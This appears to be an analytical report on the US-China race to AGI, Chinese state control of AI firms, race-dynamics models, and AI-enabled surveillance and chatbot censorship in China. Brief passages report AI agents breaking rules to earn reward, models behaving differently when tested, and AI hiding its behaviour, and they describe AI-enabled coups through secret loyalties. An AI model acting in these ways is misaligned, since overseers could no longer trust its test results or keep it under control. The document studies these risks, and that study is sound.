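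Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story dangerous because believing it could make it true. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to acquire AGI. If the United States started one because it believed that China was racing, Chinese leaders might conclude that AGI was a decisive weapon and that Washington meant to use it against them. They would then have a reason to start their own program, which Americans would take as proof that China had been racing all along.

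Something like this has already happened with chips. Chan testified that US restrictions shocked the Party-state into making self-sufficiency in chips a priority, and he compares the resulting effort to the Manhattan Project. The story may also weaken people in China who want more caution. The White House opened its July 2025 AI plan by saying that the United States was in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

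Still, Americans have been talking about an AI race with China since 2017, and by May 2026 the Chinese government had not pooled the country's computing power for an AGI program. Either talk of a race is slow to provoke one, or Beijing decides its AI policy largely for other reasons. China might also race even if the United States held back, since Chinese leaders can see for themselves what the best models do.

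Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about Beijing, a Chinese company could still reach AGI first, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones without a national AGI program.

### Whether the Chinese state is trying to build AGI

China's main AI policy is the AI Plus initiative, which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in detail in August 2025. It promotes the use of AI in industry, science, public services and consumer products, and sets a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. According to Transformer, it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, a view close to Ding's.

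The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 mentions AGI only as something to "explore". It uses much stronger language about breaking through US export controls, and Chan quotes its call for "extraordinary measures", particularly on semiconductors. So the government seems willing to announce a crash program when it wants one. Its reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 also suggests that it cares more about making chips at home than about getting as much compute as possible now.

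The openness of Chinese AI is further evidence against a state race to AGI. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, note that Beijing has championed open-source AI, including at international meetings. If Chinese leaders believed that the first AGI would decide who dominates the world, it would be strange to let DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their best work, where American rivals can use it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also report that most of China's influential policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent and consider current methods promising but probably inadequate for reaching it.

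Public documents and speeches do not rule out a secret program, and Rendall and colleagues limit their judgment to what China says and does in public. But a secret program of the kind Silicon Valley considers necessary would need an enormous number of chips, which would be hard to collect without anyone noticing.

Some Chinese companies do openly want to build AGI, including Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. They spend far less than American companies. Chan contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. But lower spending is weak evidence that Chinese developers are less serious, because they also have less capital and cannot freely buy the best chips.

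Chinese leaders have also shown interest in AGI. In April 2023, the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body below its Standing Committee, called for attention to developing AGI and preventing its risks. The state also invests heavily in AI. Chan describes a $138 billion national venture capital fund that has "embodied AI" (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) among its main targets. The state-owned Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan of investment. It is hard to say how much of this money is for AGI, since funding warehouse robots, for example, supports AI but not necessarily AGI.

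William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have studied Chinese scientific papers and official plans for years. They argue that China is making a more deliberate effort to reach AGI, by several routes, including research inspired by the brain. Their 2025 report on Wuhan describes a state-backed effort to put embodied AI to work across the city and treats it as a path to AGI. If they are right, looking for a Chinese copy of OpenAI is the wrong way to find China's AGI effort.

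Transformer's reporting is consistent with part of this account. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both think that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. The state supports research on several possible paths to AGI, but that does not show that it is in a hurry or that it expects AGI to bring dominance.

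The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which can suggest a broadly useful tool more than a machine that matches people at everything. The Politburo's statement and the line in the five-year plan could therefore both refer to the more modest technology.

On this evidence, the Chinese state funds research that might lead to AGI and allows companies to pursue it, but there is little sign that it has made being first a national goal. It was therefore wrong, or at least premature, in 2026 to describe the US and Chinese governments as racing each other to AGI. That could change quickly. NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence, and a government that has not set out to build AGI could decide to do so once it sees a machine that looks like AGI.

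### Whether the state could claim a company's AGI

If a private company built AGI, the Party-state would have several ways to press it to hand over the system or use it for the state. Some rest on written law and others on ownership or habit.

Western officials cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017 more often than any other Chinese law on this subject. Article 7 requires all organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law. As worded, this could cover a demand for a model's weights or for help in using the model. But the law is about intelligence work, and it does not mention AI models or say that the state may take over a company's technology. It also doesn't prove that Beijing already controls DeepSeek's models, because the state may not have used this power. Similarly, China's rule on reporting software flaws might give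 the state early access to flaws that an AI discovers, but the rule doesn't show that the state has used it this way.

The party also has a presence inside companies. Its constitution calls for a party organization wherever at least three members work, and Chinese company law requires companies to provide the conditions for that organization's activities. In a private firm, the organization is supposed to carry out party policy and oversee compliance with the law, not run the business. It could probably tell officials what the company was building, but it is much less clear whether it could force a founder to hand over a model.

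Owning shares can give the state more direct influence over a company. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a seat on its board. DeepSeek also has state-owned shareholders, but they cannot outvote its founder, who holds a majority.

The state can also try to keep researchers from leaving. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States over security concerns. That suggests the government considers their knowledge worth protecting, but it does not show that the government directs their research.

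How the state has treated powerful companies it disagreed with is a better guide than any of these formal powers. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. Jack Ma, the founder of both companies, had publicly criticized the regulators the month before. He was one of the richest people in China, but he could not prevent them from stopping the listing. Chinese regulators already tell companies what their chatbots may say.

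Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think a law passed in April 2025, which promises private companies stronger protection for their rights, may signal a relaxation of state control. That may prove true for ordinary business, but it is hard to imagine the party showing the same restraint toward a company whose technology could threaten its hold on power. Since nobody has built an AGI yet, we can only infer that the state would take control of one, but the inference is strong.

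The state would still have to act before DeepSeek published the weights, and officials who do not expect AGI soon might not recognize it in time. Once the weights were public, the Party-state could use the model like everyone else but could not keep it to itself. Publication would therefore remove most of the advantage China might have had over other countries, but it would not reduce the danger to people in China.

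## The case that an American lead would not make AGI safe

Another group of critics accepts that AGI would be dangerous in the hands of the Party-state, but denies that an American lead would remove the danger. Some think nobody knows how to control AGI, so it matters little which government the first developer to build it answers to. Others expect people to be able to control it, but worry about which Americans would have that control.

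### If nobody can control AGI

In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark (2024) replied to Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies by distinguishing an arms race from a suicide race. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes. Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because he expects that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it.

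Researchers could try to restrain a system smarter than they are, or to align it, which means giving it goals that people would be happy for it to pursue. Tegmark thinks both problems are far from solved. Developers mostly train models not to say harmful things, which may not change what a model would do. He also expects the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and researchers know even less about aligning such hybrids. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He argued that a company with a plan would have no good reason to hide it, because if it lost the race it would want the winner's AGI to be under control.

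The evidence for this worry has grown since 2024. Developers train models by rewarding them for results, and capable models often earn the reward in ways nobody intended. Rendall and colleagues cite the Hugging Face attack as a case of AI agents knowingly breaking rules to get a reward. They add that frontier models can often detect when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently in response, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

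This evidence shows that developers do not fully control current AI, but not that they will be unable to control AGI. If the missing research would take two more years, a two-year lead would be extremely valuable because the leader could wait for it. Tegmark's argument is therefore stronger against the "scaling quickly" that Amodei recommended in 2024 than against the slowdown he has supported since September 2026.

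One reader replied to Tegmark that the disagreement depends on whether loss of control is more likely than permanent authoritarianism. The reader put Amodei's estimate of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25%, and guessed that he would put permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone who believed those numbers might well risk losing control to be first. But the two dangers are not independent, because AGI could entrench the Party-state only if someone can control AGI. If nobody can, a China-first AGI would end the Chinese Communist Party's rule along with everyone else's.

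Tegmark's alternative is tool AI, which people can control and use for specific goals, such as driving safely or developing medicines. Each country would allow tool AI that met its safety standards, as it does with drugs and aircraft, but would forbid AGI until a developer could give a numerical guarantee of safety. He compares this to jet engines, which he says regulators require to have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, and then to press other countries to follow.

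This would do less to limit repression. Software that recognizes faces or reads intercepted messages is also tool AI, so the Party-state could keep making its surveillance harsher. It would lack only the AGI that might let it rule without human enforcers.

### A model of the race

Even developers who care about safety might neglect it in a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of when this would happen.

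In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

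A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward its rivals. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A small *μ* means that cutting corners matters more than skill.

Suppose there are two teams, *μ* is 2, *e* is 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Both start with total safety. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, a gain of 0.005. But it also adds a 1% risk of disaster to the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. These cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut corners, and the risk of disaster is zero.

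With five teams, the gain from cutting safety is the same, but each team would have won only a fifth of the time, so the expected loss falls to 0.002. Every team therefore cuts its safety until none can gain by changing its own level alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. That happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 0.4 here, so the risk of disaster is 60%.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and if all the teams happen to be weak, a reckless one wins. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners whenever it sees a rival close behind. With *μ* at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

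| | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These percentages illustrate that enmity, extra competitors and knowledge of the rankings can each make a race more dangerous. They are not forecasts, since nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for the real competition. There are also exceptions. For example, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams makes the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

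### A large lead and a narrow one

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is 0.25 ahead and *e* is 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.35. That would give the second team about a 35% chance of success, which it prefers to certain defeat. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety level to 0.25, so that the second team could not overtake it even by taking no precautions. The risk of disaster is then 75%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

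This supports Amodei's view that a large lead is safer than a narrow one, and it also suggests that reducing enmity could bring the same benefit. In the model, halving enmity makes the leader exactly as safe as doubling its lead would, up to the point where the leader is completely safe.

But the model assumes that a team can achieve total safety by going slowly enough. If Tegmark is right, no team can yet do so at any speed, and a lead helps only if it lasts until researchers learn how.

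The lead in the model is the lead over whichever team is second, and that team might also be American. If Anthropic were slightly ahead of OpenAI, putting Chinese developers another year behind would do nothing to stop the two American companies from cutting corners to beat each other. Export controls alone would therefore not make AGI safer. A national lead helps only if something also restrains competition among American companies, such as the legal speed limits that Amodei proposed in November 2026.

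*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to two states that choose between racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and pausing. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing to a rival. Both states pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear defeat more. Racing is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these two cases, they might both pause if they trusted each other.

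In another case, the leader pauses and the other state keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake. This is a problem for the plan to use an American lead to improve safety, because the lead might make the United States more careful and China less so. How likely this is depends on how dangerous Chinese leaders think superintelligence would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see the danger, and cite a finding that 64% of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, but that is little evidence of what the Politburo thinks.

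### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes the main premise of the people it criticizes, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. It argues that if this is true, racing to build superintelligence is too dangerous.

An AI that could defeat the Chinese military could presumably defeat the American military too, so losing control of it would be a disaster for its owner. It would also have to improve very quickly, or other countries could catch up. That speed would leave its developers little time to work out how to control each new version.

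The same premise makes war more likely. If Chinese leaders thought an American project was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they might attack its data centers while they still could, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles. The United States could hardly hide a project that large. If the project's security were poor enough for Chinese spies to steal the AI, the United States would lose its lead.

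Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that either country would start such a war. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would be much greater if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, or if a crisis over Taiwan, the source of many of the world's advanced chips, happened during a race.

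Katzke and Futerman have a good reply to people who expect AGI to bring total dominance. They have less to say to people who expect a large but gradual advantage in industry and weapons, which would be worth competing for and might never seem urgent enough to justify an attack. They answer that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. This would be hard in practice, because companies might develop both with the same data centers and researchers.

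### Who would control an American AGI

Even if American developers learn to control AGI, somebody has to give it orders. Katzke and Futerman point out that if AGI gave the United States a decisive advantage over China, it would also give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over other Americans.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how those people could seize power. A president or chief executive could make an AI workforce personally loyal, so it would carry out orders that soldiers and officials would refuse. Someone could build a secret loyalty into an AI that other people trusted, such as one that runs military equipment. Or a few insiders could keep the best AI for strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking to themselves until they were strong enough to act. Forethought, the research group behind the report, thinks that heads of state,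 military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely plotters, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

Amodei shares some of these worries, which is why he wants laws to bind democratic governments. The critics argue that a race makes such safeguards harder to build. A program meant to beat China has to move quickly and keep secrets, but courts, legislators and journalists need time and information to do their work. Katzke and Futerman also argue that an AGI would need principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason that we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders, but there is no agreement on what those principles should be.

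Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and giving several parties access to the most capable systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers, so that no single developer can compromise all of it. Relying on several developers conflicts with the usual lesson of the race model, that fewer teams are safer. Merging the American developers into one national project would end the race among them, but would also make it easier for a few people to seize power. Keeping several developers and regulating them all would avoid the worst of both problems, if the regulation worked.

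In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department had a public dispute over the company's restrictions on using its AI for surveillance. Some people may find this reassuring, because a company that can refuse the government is a check on it, and it is hard to imagine DeepSeek openly resisting the Chinese army in the same way. But this check depends on the convictions of a few unelected executives, and a government with several suppliers can look for one that will accept its terms. Buying from several companies makes a coup by a developer harder, but it does not stop a government from using AI against its own citizens.

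### Whether a bad outcome could be reversed

None of this shows that an American AGI would be as dangerous as a Chinese one. A citizen of neither country raised the question in a forum debate called *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* Several replies relied on the US's ability to correct mistakes through the courts, a free press and elections every four years. If AGI destroyed most people's jobs, for example, American politics could change direction within an election or two, while China's might not.

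Another participant, by contrast, thought the Party-state was more likely than the United States to share the wealth from AGI, because American wages had stagnated while the rich grew much richer. Others replied that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and prefers to spend on industry and military strength during recessions. They also cited the police state in Xinjiang as a sign that the party would treat people badly if it had no need to please them.

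There was also an argument for expecting American developers to notice problems earlier than Chinese developers. The United States has independent organizations that test AI and researchers who have resigned from companies over safety, and at least in early 2025 China seemed to have far fewer of both. Chinese researchers do discuss the risks, however, including extinction.

These are good reasons to prefer an American AGI to a Chinese one, but much weaker reasons to think an American AGI would be safe. Elections and courts restrain American leaders today partly because officials, soldiers and police officers usually accept election results and obey court rulings, and an AI workforce could replace them. Four years between presidential elections is also a long time if AI is improving itself. American institutions could probably reverse a bad decision early on, but they would have much less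 chance against a leader who already had an obedient AGI.

The comparison is harder for people in the rest of the world, because the benefits of American democracy go mainly to Americans. People elsewhere can't vote in either country, and the United States has used military force far from its borders more often than China has in recent decades, though one could answer that China has had less power to do so.

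One participant doubted that anybody really faces a choice between the United States and China getting AGI first. In their view, a policy such as export controls at most determines whether China gets AGI 3 to 6 months after the United States or 6 to 12 months after.

### Which government would stop a dangerous AI sooner

Victor Shih, a specialist in China's political system, suggested on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the Chinese Communist Party might restrain a rogue AI sooner than the US government would. The party is obsessed with control, he argued, and would see an AI it could not control as a threat to its power. On this view, the same desire for control that makes people distrust the party is a reason to expect it to stop a rogue AI. The party already has members inside AI companies, whereas officials in Washington have been reluctant to interfere in private business and might act only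 after a public scandal.

The obvious objection is that people in an authoritarian system often don't pass on bad news. An engineer at a Chinese company who noticed that a model was deceiving its developers would have to report it privately. The manager or official who received the report might hide it to avoid blame, or because the company was under pressure to catch up with the Americans. Soviet officials played down the Chernobyl disaster, and one participant in the forum debate cited the party's suppression of information about the origins of COVID. An American engineer can go to a newspaper or to Congress if the company does nothing.

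Shih may be right that the party would act more decisively once it understood the danger. But it might find out later, and if the AI hides its behavior, finding out late could be fatal. His argument also gives no reason to expect less repression. A party that restrains AI to stay in power will not object to using it for the same purpose, and the better Chinese developers became at making AGI obey, the more useful it would be to the police.

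### How far ahead is far enough

Amodei's plan requires American leaders to decide that their lead is big enough for them to slow down. In December 2026, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, argued in ChinaTalk that they would never feel ready. When she visited Washington, several people told her that the United States should first get further ahead and would then be more comfortable slowing down. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

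Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones on general measures of capability, yet people keep saying that China is catching up or about to win. Qian thinks this is because they also count China's other apparent strengths, such as producing electricity, training engineers or getting AI into widespread use. In her view, these strengths would do little to help China overtake the United States during a slowdown. More electricity, for instance, does not make up for missing chips. But people anxious about losing can always find another Chinese advantage to worry about, so a larger lead in models will not reassure them, and "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulation.

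Qian's claim is a psychological one and hard to test. Amodei is a partial counterexample, since he called for a slowdown when the United States was only six or seven months ahead, but David Sacks drew the opposite conclusion from a similar lead. The race model gives another reason to take her claim seriously. In that model, a team needs a lead equal to its enmity to be completely safe, so if Americans grow more afraid of China as their lead grows, they may be no more willing to slow down.

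The US government could prove her wrong by announcing in advance how large a lead it needs and what it will do once it has that lead. Anthropic has set a target of 12 to 24 months, but it has not said that American developers should slow down when they reach it.

### An agreement to hold back

If a lead alone cannot make AGI safe, the remaining option is for both countries to hold back together. Katzke and Futerman illustrate why a government might refuse. Suppose American leaders think they have a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence if they build it. If they hold back, they think there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider as bad as losing control themselves. They will then build it, because a 10% risk of disaster is better than a 20% risk. But an agreement with China that brought the 20% below 10% would make holding back the safer choice.

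Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Many people see it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other will. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each country enough confidence to hold back.

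The result depends entirely on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 12, each country would race even if certain that the other would not. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes the pessimistic view and describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know that AGI is unsafe but fear the other side's AGI more, because everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize.

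Katzke and Futerman reply that winning alone is worth little once we count the risks of war, loss of control and the end of democracy. This is probably right for a country as a whole, but it may not be for the leader who decides whether to race. A president or party secretary who expected to control AGI personally might see the concentration of power as a benefit.

Verification is the other obstacle. Arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to detect cheating also reveal military secrets. This would be a severe problem for AI in general, since armies and businesses use much the same systems. Katzke and Futerman think verification would be easier for superintelligence, because building it would require enormous data centers that satellites could see. They acknowledge that this would change if developers learned to train such a system across many smaller sites or with much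 less computing power.

In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Talks are a long way from a treaty, but on these models they could help even without one, by reducing enmity or by giving each side some reason to believe that the other will hold back. If one country shows that it is holding back, it becomes safer for the other to do the same, but showing how close it is to AGI could have the opposite effect, because in the race model two hostile rivals take the most risks when each knows exactly how far the other has got.

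## What AI already does for surveillance and censorship in China

Chinese police have been buying AI since at least 2013, so there is evidence, of varying quality, about how the Party-state uses systems far weaker than AGI. Economists have measured the effect of facial recognition on protest, but only up to 2020. Researchers have measured what Chinese chatbots refuse to say. Much less is known about how useful language models are to censors and police officers, because the people who use them don't publish the results.

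### Facial recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether protests lead Chinese police to buy facial recognition, and whether it then prevents further protests. They searched nearly three million contracts that Chinese government bodies signed between 2013 and 2019 for those with any of 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition software. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of these. One, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, was for a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

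The study's data on unrest came from a database that extracts events from news reports around the world. It contained 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. Censorship could distort these numbers, but the results were similar for all three types of event, even though some are more politically sensitive than others. The study then compared 344 prefectures (the level of government below a province) from one quarter to the next.

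Security agencies bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras after unrest. According to the paper, about 18 extra incidents in a prefecture were associated with roughly 0.7 extra facial recognition contracts in the following quarter, compared with an average of 1.7.

Some other factor could have caused both the unrest and the police's AI purchases. A booming city, for instance, might have more labor disputes and also more money for software. Beraja and colleagues controlled for local income, population and government revenue. They then used the weather, because a thunderstorm can keep people at home but has no obvious direct effect on a police force's software budget. Local weather alone did not predict unrest well, because on most days nobody was about to protest, but it mattered on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. They used an algorithm to find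 the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted local unrest. When they looked only at the unrest that the weather predicted, they found that the police still bought more AI afterward.

So unrest probably does cause the purchases, but the size of the effect is less certain. The main estimate based on the weather is nearly twice the simple one, and it depends on how the algorithm happens to divide the data. Across 100 random divisions, the median estimate was close to the simple one.

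It is harder to tell whether the AI works. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at how much unrest rose in each prefecture when the weather favored it. The rise was about a quarter smaller where the police had already accumulated one standard deviation (a measure of how much prefectures typically differ) more AI than average, and about half as large where they had also accumulated more cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference, perhaps because there is too much video for people to watch. AI bought by hospitals, schools and state banks made no clear difference either, which suggests that police use of AI matters, not just having a modern and well-run local government.

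This evidence is weaker than the evidence about purchases because police forces don't acquire AI at random, even though the weather is random. A force that buys a lot of AI may also recruit more informers or arrest more organizers. "AI-tocracy" tests several such explanations, including police hiring and local leaders' hopes of promotion, but could not test them all. Its basic estimate is also statistically significant only at the 10% level, though it meets the usual 5% standard after adjusting for population.

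The paper also reports that police departments that bought facial recognition were hiring fewer officers a year later, and that more of their new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some evidence for the AGI argument's premise that AI can replace the people who carry out repression. But the replacement was partial, since the police still needed people to analyze what the software produced.

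Repression also helped the companies. Two years after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of these were for commercial customers. Companies with such contracts were also more likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other, partly because the contracts can give companies access to police data. They acknowledge that most of the new products were small advances.

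*AI-tocracy* says that AI "entrenches the regime", but it measures local unrest rather than entrenchment and leaves out national events. A government that faces fewer local protests is not necessarily harder to remove, and the paper does not attribute China's stability mainly to AI. Its main analysis also leaves out contracts that provincial governments signed, which make up almost 40% of the security contracts in Xinjiang, so it misses much of what the police bought in the region where surveillance was heaviest.

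### The police platform in Xinjiang

From late 2016, the Chinese government subjected the 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang to mass detention and political indoctrination. By 2019, up to one million people were in "political education" camps, according to credible estimates. The police chose many of their targets with the help of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a system that combines data about everyone in the region and sends officers the names of people it flags as suspicious.

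Officers used the platform through a mobile app. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is based on a copy of this app, which a Berlin security company reverse-engineered. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they could read the app's code, forms and instructions but not the files on people. They examined a version from November 2017, and the platform may work differently now.

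Officers recorded people's height to the centimeter and the color of their cars, and linked these details to their national identity numbers. The platform also tracked the location of phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitored people's electricity use and their use of gas stations.

Many of the reasons for suspicion were everyday activities. A person could attract an investigation by using a phone registered in someone else's name, using more electricity than normal, leaving their home district without police permission, or having a relative who got a new phone number. The authorities treated 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks, which people use to get around internet censorship. They were also interested in people who did not socialize with their neighbors or who often avoided using the front door.

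The Chinese government said its systems targeted terrorists "with precision". The app did prompt officers to look for violent material, but Human Rights Watch found that many, perhaps most, of the behaviors the app covered had no clear connection to terrorism.

Some of the people the platform named could not leave their district or enter public places, and others went to prison or to a camp. According to leaked police documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, the platform produced 24,412 names in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of these people to camps and put another 706 in criminal detention.

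None of this required very advanced AI. A simple rule can flag a phone whose user is not its registered owner. The system was powerful because the police could collect and combine data on everyone and faced no court or newspaper that might stop them.

Software helped choose the victims, but a great many people did most of the work of repression. Officials went from home to home asking questions and typing in the answers. Officers investigated the people the platform flagged, and officials decided whom to detain.

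The app helped control these people too. Senior officials used it to assign tasks to their subordinates and score their performance. So even without an AGI to replace these enforcers, the authorities could make it harder for them to work slowly or quietly leave tasks undone.

Xinjiang is an extreme case, but it has features in common with the rest of China. Human Rights Watch describes a national effort, begun around 2000, to connect police databases, and says the police are planning and building systems with similar basic designs throughout the country. Surveillance in Xinjiang also depended on an unusual number of police officers, checkpoints and home visits, so similar systems elsewhere do not mean the same level of surveillance.

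### What Chinese chatbots may say

The Party-state has to control language models as well as use them, because a chatbot that answers honestly could tell millions of people what the censors have removed from the internet. China therefore issued rules for generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), describe the rules as an extension of the existing system, in which companies do the censoring and the Cyberspace Administration of China punishes those that don't do enough.

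China's rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the service to the public. In 2024, 238 services completed this process. By November 2025, the total was 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS, a European institute that studies Asia.

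A technical standard from February 2024 explains how companies should prepare for the assessment. They need a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. They must also write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it has to refuse at least 95% of them. They need another 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. To pass, a chatbot therefore has to give acceptable answers about politics rather than avoid the subject altogether.

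Companies can censor a chatbot by removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, or putting a separate filter between the model and the user. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that some services end the whole conversation. Baidu's Ernie Bot, for example, sometimes suggested a change of topic and then erased what the user and the chatbot had written.

The Cyberspace Administration also checks what companies do after they launch. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the security company 360 had improved its detection of politically sensitive content. These are the regulator's own claims, but they clearly indicate what it wants companies to do.

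### How much the models censor

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five from the United States. They asked about subjects such as protests, dissidents and Taiwan, and repeated each question in up to 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM (an early model from the company now called Z.ai) 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time.

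Chinese models may refuse more often because they learn from text that the government has already censored. If this were the main cause, switching to English should remove most of the difference. The Chinese models refused less often in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages. On 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese models refused far less often and came much closer to the American models, so they weren't just worse at answering questions.

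ChatGLM, the most open of the four Chinese models, was also the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. That fits the idea that the rules cause the censorship, but one model is little evidence, and ChatGLM's origins in a university might also explain its openness. Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that the rules are the cause. But the regulator openly requires companies to filter political content, so the rules probably explain much of the difference.

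The Chinese models also gave more false answers. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes by a model trained on little text about a censored subject. Whatever their cause, false answers can do more harm than refusals, because someone who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. In the IPS interview *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), Fergus Ryan of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) makes the claim in the title.

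In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation similarly reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American models it tested. The US government wants American AI to win, so these results deserve some caution, but they are consistent with Pan and Xu's independent study.

The censorship also covers images. For *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), ASPI researchers tested how Chinese models respond to 200 images likely to trigger censorship, and found controls at several layers of the models and the services built around them. A protester can evade a keyword filter by posting a photograph of a banner, so a model that understands images closes one of the older gaps in Chinese censorship.

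All these tests are somewhat old. The newest Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study is a DeepSeek model from 2025, and companies often change their filters. Pan and Xu also accessed the models through the developer interface, so ordinary users of a chatbot app may see more censorship than the study found.

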